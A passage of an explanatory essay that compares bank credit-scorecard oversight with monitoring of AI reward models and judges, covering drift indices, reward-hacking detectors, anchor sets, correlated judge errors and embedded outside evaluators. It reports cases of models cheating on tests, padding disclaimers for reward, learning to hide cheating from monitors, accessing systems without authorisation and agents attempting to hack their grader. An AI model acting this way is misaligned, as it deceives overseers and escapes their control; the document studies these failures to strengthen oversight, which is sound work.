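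Suppose two applicants each score 620, and one is about to lose their job. A lender that keeps its loans finds out and rejects that applicant, while a lender that sells its loans doesn't ask and approves both. Borrowers with a score of 620 now default more often, although nobody has changed the formula.

The share of subprime loans that lenders sold in this way grew from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Over the same period, the share of the variation in interest rates explained by the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio rose from 3% to almost 50%, which suggests that lenders had stopped using other information. Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. It predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall grew as securitisation did. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores, small down payments or little paperwork,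 for whom private knowledge had mattered most. When they tested a similar model on low-paperwork loans made in 1999 and 2000, before most of the growth in securitisation, its errors averaged about zero.

Falling house prices also caused defaults, but about half of the error remained after Rajan and colleagues allowed for prices and refitted the model on more recent loans. Lenders' behaviour therefore explains part of the failure, probably a large part.

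The average credit score of these borrowers rose from 611 to 636 between 1997 and 2006. Anyone who monitored only the scores would have thought the loans were getting safer. Counting defaults in each score band would have exposed the problem, but as late as two years after the lender made the loans.

### Reward scores during training

Reinforcement learning selects answers for the score a grader gives them, just as the subprime lenders selected loans for the numbers that investors paid for, but it does so far more thoroughly.

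Suppose a company divides reward scores into four bands, each holding a quarter of the policy's answers at the start. After some training the shares, from lowest band to highest, are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the index is 0.23, as before. Later they are 2%, 8%, 20% and 70%, and the index is about 1.25, five times the customary mark for rebuilding a model. But training is meant to raise scores, and the index would be the same whether the policy had learned to write better answers or to exploit the grader. It would also be the same if the shares were reversed and the scores had collapsed, because the formula ignores the order of the bands.

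In *SimHack*'s coding experiments (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or a weaker check that the model could cheat. An honest solution and a successful cheat both earned 3.5, so no statistic based on the rewards alone could have separated them.

The PSI is still useful for tracking things that training isn't supposed to change, such as the mix of prompts. If a company adds a new source of prompts and the share about medicine doubles, the grader may be working outside the range that validators approved, much like a credit scorecard validated on other borrowers and then applied to students. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes the PSI as a standard tool for monitoring language models in use.

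### Telling improvement from exploitation

The most direct check is to collect fresh human labels on the policy's current answers and repeat the validators' accuracy test at intervals during training. Suppose the grader ranked 75% of 500 pairs correctly at the start and now ranks 65% of 500 new pairs correctly. The standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, so the ten-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The company should then stop relying on the grader for these answers, even if the scores look good. It can collect new labels and retrain the grader, or return to an earlier copy of the policy.

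Labelling takes time, so the company needs quicker signals between rounds. One is the gap between the grader's score and a reference score, which may come from a second grader or, for code, from tests the policy never sees. If both scores rise, the improvement is more likely to be real. If the grader's score keeps rising while the reference score falls, training has probably passed the peak of the over-optimisation curve.

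KL divergence takes even less extra work to monitor, because the company usually calculates it already. It measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether it has improved. Its best use may be to schedule the other checks. A company could order new labels each time the policy moves a set distance, instead of every week, so that runs in which the policy changes faster are checked more often.

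High-scoring answers may also start to look odd. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, during the training of its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to pile up disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a copy of the model from before it learned these habits, and changed the tasks.

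A company can count such features automatically, but the usual PSI thresholds would suit them badly. If the share of answers that mention a reviewer rises fiftyfold, from 0.1% to 5%, the PSI is about 0.19, still below the threshold for rebuilding. For rare features, a company would do better to track the ratio of the new share to the old. Counting also misses features that nobody has thought of, so someone should regularly read a sample of the highest-scoring answers without a checklist.

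These signals stop working if they become part of the reward. A policy penalised for mentioning a reviewer may stop mentioning one. Deng and colleagues warn that a model may learn to hide its cheating from a monitor whose output counts towards the reward. Investors had a similar effect on the credit score by paying for it. When Anthropic added a classifier to its training tasks in 2026 to catch attempts to break out of the test environment, it modified the classifier to avoid teaching the model to evade detection.

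### Experiments in catching reward hacking

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, with more than 19 million answers. Each run had a loophole that let the model cheat, either by writing the function that tested its own code or by memorising the answers to example tests printed in the prompt. Hidden tests helped the researchers separate real solutions from cheats and track cheating at each training step. They defined the onset of cheating as the first step at which at least half of the answers were cheats.

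How often a model cheated before training did not determine when cheating took over. Some models that seldom cheated at first found the loophole and were soon using it widely, while others that cheated more at first took longer. The training set-up mattered a good deal. Cheating tended to take over sooner when the model wrote more answers to each prompt, probably because a rare trick has more chances to appear. If a trick turns up once in 1,000 answers, a set of 16 answers will include it 1.6% of the time and a set of 64 will 6.2% of the time. Cheating also seemed to take over sooner when the model started with easy problems.

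The researchers then built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve, cheat on or fail each problem, and how success on one problem changes its behaviour on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict the onset for eight different set-ups of a model with 4 billion. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Five real runs of the same set-up gave a worse estimate, off by 23.5%. The researchers also used the simulator to help choose four orderings of the problems, which delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orderings.

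Banks have nothing quite like this forecast of when a scorecard will fail, and an AI company could use it to decide when to check most closely. But the simulator needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems, and it only covers loopholes that someone has already found and can detect. A company would also want an alarm long before half of the answers were cheats.

Language models can look for cheating where no hidden tests exist. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked six of them to rate how suspicious 5,021 records of model behaviour were, without training them for the task. The best ranked hacks above honest records about 96% of the time (an AUC of 0.962). The results were worse on records of agents using tools over many steps, which companies increasingly train their models to do. On these records, the four strongest detectors that covered all the data were 10.7 to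 15.9 points less accurate than on the rest, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The two groups of records also differed in other ways, so tool use may not be the cause.

False alarm rates varied even more, from 2.2% of honest records for the lowest detector to 35.3% for the highest. Even the lower rate is a problem when cheating is rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers are cheats, a detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 2.2% of the rest produces 308 flags, of which 218 are false. At 35.3%, there would be nearly 3,500 false flags.

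Someone has to review those flags, and psychological research cited in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (Breeden, 2025) shows that people who watch for rare failures become desensitised and begin to trust the machine. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, where reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

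Another approach is to watch the model's internal activity while it writes. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of reward hacking often appear in this activity before they appear in the final output. This could give earlier warning, but the evidence comes from a single benchmark and a few model families, and the method might not work on other kinds of tasks.

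### When the judge changes

A reward model stays fixed until its developer retrains it, but an AI judge may change without its user's knowledge. Many companies use a judge through a vendor's service, and the vendor can replace the underlying model. *The Dice Roll Method* cites research in which ChatGPT's accuracy and style changed between snapshots while the version label stayed the same. A company can also change its own judge with a small edit to the rubric.

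If a judge's scores fall, the product may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. To tell these apart, a team can have the current judge regularly rescore an anchor set, which is a fixed collection of answers that people have already labelled. Because the answers and labels don't change, a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge.

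*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this on two public datasets with human ratings, one of assistant answers and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and the judge changed after the first 300. After every fifth item, the judge also rescored one of 200 anchors. In one test, Li replaced one Gemini model with another that was more lenient by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchors revealed the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers, after a median of about 500 items, and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries. With only 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, they revealed it in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

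The choice of alarm matters as much as the number of anchors. Li describes the usual practice as a test at the 5% level, repeated with every new observation. On the assistant answers, this raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance for a false alarm. Li's method works like repeated betting that the judge has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by ten is at most 10%, however often anyone checks. This method gave false alarms in about 3% of streams.

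A stricter judge is harder to diagnose because it lowers the product's scores, which sets off the alarm meant to detect a worse product. Li gave the same model a harsher scoring prompt that told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. The rule attributed the drop to the judge if the anchors raised an alarm before the product alarm or within a set number of items after it. With a limit of 50 items, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 of 120 runs on assistant answers. With a limit of 300, this fell to 10. In half of those runs the product had also become worse, but the rule was designed to identify only the judge. A team that restores its old judge should therefore test the product again.

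Li studied products in use, but a change of judge in the middle of training could do more damage, because the policy would start learning from a different standard. A uniform change would often be harmless, because many training methods compare each answer with the average for the same prompt, and adding 0.07 to every score leaves those differences the same. But the change to the new Gemini judge was not uniform. Its scores correlated with the old judge's at 0.91 for accuracy on summaries but at only 0.46 for verbosity on assistant answers, so a policy trained under both would have been taught to treat length quite differently by each.

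Most of this is cheap to prevent. A company can keep the judge on one version where the vendor allows it, treat every edit to a rubric as a new grader, and run the old and new versions on the anchors before switching. At Li's price of about $0.0016 per call to the stronger judge, 240 anchor checks would cost less than 40 cents. The human labels cost much more, but the company can reuse them.

Anchors can't reveal that a policy is exploiting a frozen reward model, however badly, because the model always gives them the same scores and the policy's new answers are not among them. Stable anchor scores can show that the grader hasn't changed, but the company needs labels on current answers to check whether it still works. An anchor set also becomes less useful over time, since a new judge may score the old answers exactly as the previous one did but differ on kinds of answer that didn't exist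 when the company chose the set.

### Quarterly reports and training runs

Reviewing a bank's scorecard every quarter is reasonable when defaults take up to two years to appear. A two-week AI training run could start, go wrong and finish between two quarterly reports. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that bank-style review assumes a model behaves consistently from one review to the next, and that continuously retrained systems break this assumption by design. A vendor's upgrade can also shift these systems' results without setting off an alert. Breeden concludes that banks adopting generative AI must prioritize continuous monitoring over validation before use.

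That seems right for graders in training, though validation remains the only protection on the first day. Monitoring also has to cover the tasks a company trains on. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments, each a task with its own grader, faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings, and put them back only after fixing them.

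An AI company that saves copies of its model can go back to one from before a problem began, whereas a bank can't undo two years of bad loans. If human labels take three days to arrive, the company loses three days of training to a late alarm, about what Anthropic gave up in February. Going back works only if the company catches the problem before release. After Claude models accessed real computer systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic said that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment that severe, and that monitoring becomes harder as models advance.

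## Challenger models: a second scorer as a check

Running a second scorer beside the first can expose faults before any loans default or human labels arrive. Banks call the model in use the champion and the alternative the challenger. The same check works for reward models and AI judges only to the extent that the two scorers make different mistakes, and language models make many of the same ones.

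### Champion and challenger in lending

A bank usually builds the challenger from the same past loans as the champion, but with a different method or different inputs. If the champion is a points-based scorecard, the challenger might be a machine-learning model that picks up combinations of factors, such as a new job together with high debts. Because both models learned from the same loans, any difference in their results comes from the models, not the sample.

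Both models then score every new applicant, but the bank uses only the champion's score to decide who gets a loan. This is benchmarking, and it puts no customer or loan at risk. The applicants worth examining are those on whom the models disagree. If the champion approves someone the challenger would reject, the bank makes the loan and eventually learns which model was right. It can't learn this about applicants whom only the challenger would approve, because it never lends to them.

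A live trial fills that gap. The bank uses the challenger to decide on a small random share of applicants, perhaps 5%. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, so the bank can compare the models' approval rates and losses directly.

Suppose 100,000 people apply, the challenger decides on 5,000 of them, and each model approves 60%. The champion's borrowers default at a rate of 4%, so an equally good challenger would have about 120 defaults among its 3,000 borrowers. If it has only 90, the shortfall is 2.8 standard deviations, and the bank has good reason to switch. With the same proportions, a lender with 10,000 applicants would compare 9 defaults with an expected 12, and that difference could easily be luck.

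If the challenger does better, the bank can raise the challenger's share in steps until it becomes the champion. The bank can also keep both scores. The FDIC's credit card manual describes a "dual-scoring matrix", in which the bank approves applicants who pass both cut-offs and rejects those who fail both. For applicants who pass only one, it tracks losses for each combination of scores and adjusts the cut-offs.

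Regulators' guidance mostly covers benchmarking. The cover letter to the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) mentioned benchmarking as a monitoring tool that compares a model's inputs and outputs with estimates from alternatives. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance keeps it as an option. Live trials of challengers are largely an industry custom. The FDIC manual describes lenders testing a challenger strategy on some existing accounts while the champion strategy runs on the rest, but presents this as a way to raise profits and control losses. It adds that smaller banks may lack the money or systems for such tests.

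### Three uses of a second grader

An AI company can use extra graders during training. In an ensemble, several reward models score each answer and training uses some combination of their scores, similar to how a lender uses a dual-scoring matrix.

A held-out grader scores the policy's answers at intervals, but its scores never enter the reward, so it works like benchmarking. The company learns that the held-out grader and the one used for the reward have begun to disagree, but not which is right.

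The equivalent of a live trial is to train a second policy with a rival grader, using the same starting point and prompts, and compare the two. People, or yet another grader, then have to judge which policy is better.

### What ensembles fixed and what they left

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment by Gao and colleagues with five reward models instead of one. All five learned from the same labels and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to match the approximate rate at which human annotators disagree.

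They tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The penalty is the variance of the five scores multiplied by a constant, here 0.5. In this invented example, one reward model badly overrates answer A:

| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
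| Answer B | 2.5 from all five | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The mean favours A, so a policy trained on it would learn to exploit the faulty reward model. The other two methods favour B.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles improved the final result over a single reward model by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Both cautious methods eliminated over-optimisation, but plain averaging still over-optimised on noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

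In *Helping or Herding?*, a Google team (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretrained models disagreed more than half the time. An ensemble needs this kind of disagreement, which the accuracy scores did not show.

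The team then used ensembles to pick the best summaries of online posts, and diversity helped modestly. With five reward models built from different pretrained models, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting policy's on 90% of prompts. The figure was 87.3% when the five shared one pretrained model, and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Some reward hacking survived even in the most diverse ensembles. In the human preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of answers were lists, but after training, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but became shorter and dropped numbers when it was for factual accuracy, presumably because a vague summary is hard to get wrong. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these habits. The models all erred in the same direction on answers far from their training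 data, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

Much of the later work has reduced the computing power that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers, and it performed about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other variants, including small add-on modules and averaging the parameters of several reward models. But members that share most of a network seem less likely to disagree about an error that comes from the shared part.

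Adding a sound grader doesn't cancel out a faulty one either. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers combined a clean AI judge with one they had biased towards answers that praise themselves, and training still produced reward hacking. When the clean judge rates two answers equally, the one that praises itself still gets a higher total. Using the lower of the two scores might have prevented this, but it couldn't help if both judges rewarded self-praise.

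### Held-out and rival graders in practice

In 2022 an Anthropic team split its preference data in two and trained a reward model on each half, using one to train the policy and the other to measure it. Eisenstein and colleagues recount that both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. They think the gap may have understated the reward hacking, because both reward models came from language models pretrained on the same text.

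Their own results support this. They checked their trained policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the training graders, and with an AI judge that was not trained on that data. They found more reward hacking with the AI judge. A held-out grader that is merely bigger than the training grader may therefore give false reassurance.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by a team at Scale AI, compared two judges by using each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. One judge was weak (GPT-4o-mini) and the other much stronger (GPT-OSS-120B), and every other setting was the same. A panel of three leading models from different companies, none of which took part in training, scored the results.

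Every 25 steps, the team took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the weak judge's policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the strong judge's policy was still improving at the end. These results would have given a company clear grounds for choosing the strong judge.

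Rival graders can be harder to compare. *SeekJudge* (2026) tested reward models for agents that operate a computer, using each to train a policy for 75 steps while a rule-based check scored the same attempts. The pass rate rose 25.0 points more when scored by the reward model CUAJudge than when scored by the rule-based check. This gap was 4.2 points for the paper's own reward model and 2.9 for OS-Themis. But the pass rate scored by OS-Themis rose only 7.9 points, compared with about 5 under the rule-based check. A small gap can mean that the grader is hard to fool, or just that the policy didn't learn much.

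Held-out graders can also share a fault with the training grader that does not come from the underlying models. Scale AI's panel of three models used the same rubrics as the training judges. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the answers of the policy trained with the strong judge to the original policy's on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors. Checking the training judge with three better judges could not reveal this fault, because they all used the same rubrics.

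The team also found a warning sign that needs no second grader. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable those answers were for the same policy without the rubric. In all four of the main runs, two on medicine and two on science, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the end of the run, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. But the new measure depends on the rubric, so it would probably miss the same omissions.

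### Shared errors

Suppose two judges each give the wrong verdict on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of cases. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the figure is

both wrong = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

where p is each judge's error rate. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
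|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% |
| One wrong | 18% | 9% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% |

The second judge gives the right verdict on 90% of the first judge's mistakes if their errors are independent, but on only 45% if their errors are correlated. The correlated judges agree more often, on 91% of cases instead of 82%, so they look more trustworthy. But when they agree, they are wrong 6% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the independent judges.

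Adding judges doesn't solve the problem. A standard formula from survey statistics converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so the limit here is 2.

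Measured correlations are often about this high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

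Some of those errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli counted a verdict as wrong whenever it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. Counting such readings as errors would make the judges seem to fail together more than they do. But how much people disagreed about each item explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger collection of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions in that study, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked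 wrong answers at random.

Newer models fit the trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of paired answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from three companies, and cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

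It's less clear how much a company gains by taking its second judge from another developer. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. But Hossain and colleagues found that, among the leading models, the correlation between developers (0.42) was about the same as the correlation among three Gemini models (0.40). Choosing another developer is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee much independence.

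Combining strong and weak judges gave more independent errors. The errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority verdict of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Weak judges make different mistakes partly because they make so many. They may be more useful for flagging cases for human review than for voting.

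Similarity between the judge and the policy also distorts scores. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks a policy's mistake as correct when it shares the mistaken belief. It also marks down right answers to questions it would get wrong itself, so it underrates models more accurate than it is. This is a problem for a company whose new policy is better than any available judge.

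Credit scorecards share errors too. Two scorecards built from data on the same accepted borrowers will both misjudge the kinds of applicants the bank used to reject. But once the bank starts lending to those applicants, their defaults will reveal the mistake, even if the scorecards agree closely.

An AI company needs human labels to check its judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set of examples to measure both the judges' accuracy and how much their errors overlap. Two judges that are each wrong 10% of the time should both be wrong on about 5 of 500 labelled pairs if their errors are independent, and on about 27 if their errors correlate at 0.5, so a set of this size would be enough to tell the two cases apart. The labelled answers should come from the current version of the model being trained, since training can lead it to answers on which the judges' errors overlap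 more.

### How selection spoils a challenger

A held-out grader is informative because the policy has not been trained to exploit its mistakes. Like the signals used to monitor drift, it stops working once it becomes part of the reward, because the policy then learns to exploit those mistakes too. Gehrmann argues that training graders and evaluation graders should share methods but not replace each other, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

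Repeatedly using the held-out score to choose between models has a similar effect, even if that score isn't used in the reward. Developers save copies of a policy during training, called checkpoints, and later pick one. Suppose a company has 20 checkpoints of equal quality, and the held-out grader's errors give their scores a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be, on average, about 3.7 points above the true level, and the company will pick that checkpoint and report an improvement that doesn't exist.

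A fresh set of prompts will remove scatter that comes from the particular test prompts, but not scatter that comes from the grader's own bias. If the grader favors confident prose, for example, the company has picked the checkpoint with the most confident prose, and new prompts won't change that. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole policies. Choosing one checkpoint from 20 applies far less optimization pressure than a training run does, but a company may make many such choices, about the mix of prompts, the wording of rubrics or the strength of the KL penalty. Each choice based on the held-out grader's scores fits the policy a little more closely to that grader's errors. Stopping a run when the held-out score peaks also does this, but the effect is mild and stopping there is usually worthwhile.

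A bank that tries 20 challengers and promotes the winner runs the same risk of rewarding luck. The next year's defaults will correct it.

A sensible rule for AI companies would be not to count a score as evidence for release if it has already influenced training or selection. Researchers often follow the part about training. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, the judge that assessed the trained models ran only at evaluation. A company would also have to keep its final judge out of the many smaller selection decisions made during development.

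In practice, that means two held-out graders, one working and one sealed. Developers could use the working grader freely to monitor runs, stop them and compare checkpoints. The sealed grader would score only the final candidate, and the company would log every use of it. If the candidate failed, the developers couldn't adjust it and retest it on the same sealed grader, because repeated attempts would select for high scores from that grader too. They would have to treat it as a working grader from then on and seal a new one.

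A suitable replacement grader is hard to find. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated at 0.56 among the leading models they tested. If a new grader's errors correlate that strongly with those of the grader it replaces, a policy selected to score well with the old grader will already have an advantage with the new one. A company could run out of AI judges that differ enough to be useful quite quickly, so it should probably reserve some human labelling for the final test.

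## Who does the checking, and with what independence

A sealed grader stays sealed only if someone other than the developers holds it. The other controls also depend on who runs them. A failed accuracy test or a drift alarm changes nothing if the people who see it want the release to go ahead, or if nobody has to act on their warnings. Banks rely on several layers of checkers, the outermost being the government. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, an arrangement Anthropic's chief executive compares to bank supervision.

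### Effective challenge in a bank

Effective challenge requires critics with expertise, independence and standing (competence, incentives and influence in the 2011 guidance). It fails if any one of these is missing. Suppose a bank's scorecard treats a blank field as "no missed payments". A validator without expertise won't spot the error. A validator whose bonus depends on new lending may spot it but leave it out of the report. If the validator lacks standing, a manager can ignore the report and launch the scorecard anyway.

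Under the 2011 guidance, validators' independence depended on pay and company culture as well as on separation from the developers. Their standing came from explicit authority, rank and the support of senior managers. A quick way to judge it is to ask whether they have ever delayed a model that the business wanted.

Large banks usually divide the work among what risk managers call three lines of defence. The first is the model's developers and the managers who use it. They own the model and answer for its faults. The second is a validation group, usually in the risk department, with its own chain of command. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board. Auditors check that the validators did their tests, that the list of models is complete and that someone fixed the faults, but they don't repeat the tests themselves.

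Suppose validators find that a scorecard underestimates defaults among the self-employed, so they approve it for salaried applicants only. Six months later an internal auditor pulls 200 recent loans and finds that 15 went to self-employed applicants, because nobody had updated the loan officers' software. The validators did their job, but the bank didn't carry out their decision, and nobody noticed until internal audit, the third line, checked the loans.

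Government examiners are outside all three lines, and at the largest American banks they work on site. *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (Ifeng, 2026) summarises a CNBC report in which Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, described their powers. They have access to internal systems and staff. They can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or force out managers, and in extreme cases they can close it. The rule of August 2026 made some of these powers harder to use. Banks can't choose their examiners. National banks pay fees that fund the OCC, but a bank can't withhold its fee because it dislikes a finding.

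### Inside an AI company

An AI company's first line is the teams that write rubrics, train reward models and watch training runs. The second line varies more. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote an internal review of the company's pilot risk report in 2025, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of its founders, so he has plenty of standing in the company but presumably also a large stake in its success.

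OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the foundation that oversees the company, which is roughly where a bank's internal auditors would report. But reviewing or receiving a risk report is different from approving each reward model before a team trains on it.

The AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett has proposed that AI companies adopt the three lines of defence and set up internal audit functions. For graders, an auditor could pick twenty training runs and check whether each used the version of the grader that validators had approved, whether the team ordered new labels when the policy had moved the agreed distance, and whether anyone who dismissed an alarm gave a reason. Little of this requires judging whether an answer is good, so the auditor wouldn't need to be a machine-learning researcher. Such an audit might have helped Anthropic, whose reviewers dismissed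 correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives.

Standing is probably the scarcest of the three conditions inside these companies. Expert testers felt that something was off about the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI released it anyway. Independence is also difficult for employees. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise to admit outside evaluators. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they are unlikely to have encouraged the remaining staff to raise objections.

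### Anthropic's terms

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes slowing AI development in three steps. The first is to embed outside evaluators inside AI companies with ongoing access. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes". Amodei cites the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other leading developers.

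The proposal is about AI safety in general, but Amodei's description covers graders because they are part of the training pipeline. One of his two stated reasons for slowing down is an incident in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack into the grader that was evaluating them.

Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final model could not have caught this incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. The argument applies even more strongly to graders. Testing a finished chatbot may reveal that it flatters people, but it won't reveal which reward caused the flattery or whether the next model is training on the same reward.

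On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and have desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto them. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and that to be independent, they can't own shares in the company they evaluate.

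Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR under earlier, stricter terms that let Anthropic redact any part of the review or block it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Removing the veto still matters, because an evaluator who knows a company can block a report may soften it in advance.

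Anthropic has a second embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluations directly, although it said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't yet exist. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A big customer has good reason to want safe models, but it also has a business relationship to protect, and a bank examiner with ties like these would have to step aside.

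### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar employee-like access in September. On 16 November the company announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of each assessor's task.

| Assessor | Task | Closest contact with graders |
|---|---|---|
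| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Examines whether training rewarded such behaviour |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sees answers from training, saved checkpoints and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Covers tests for reward hacking |
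| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models to monitor and debug training | Might trace a behaviour back to a fault in training |

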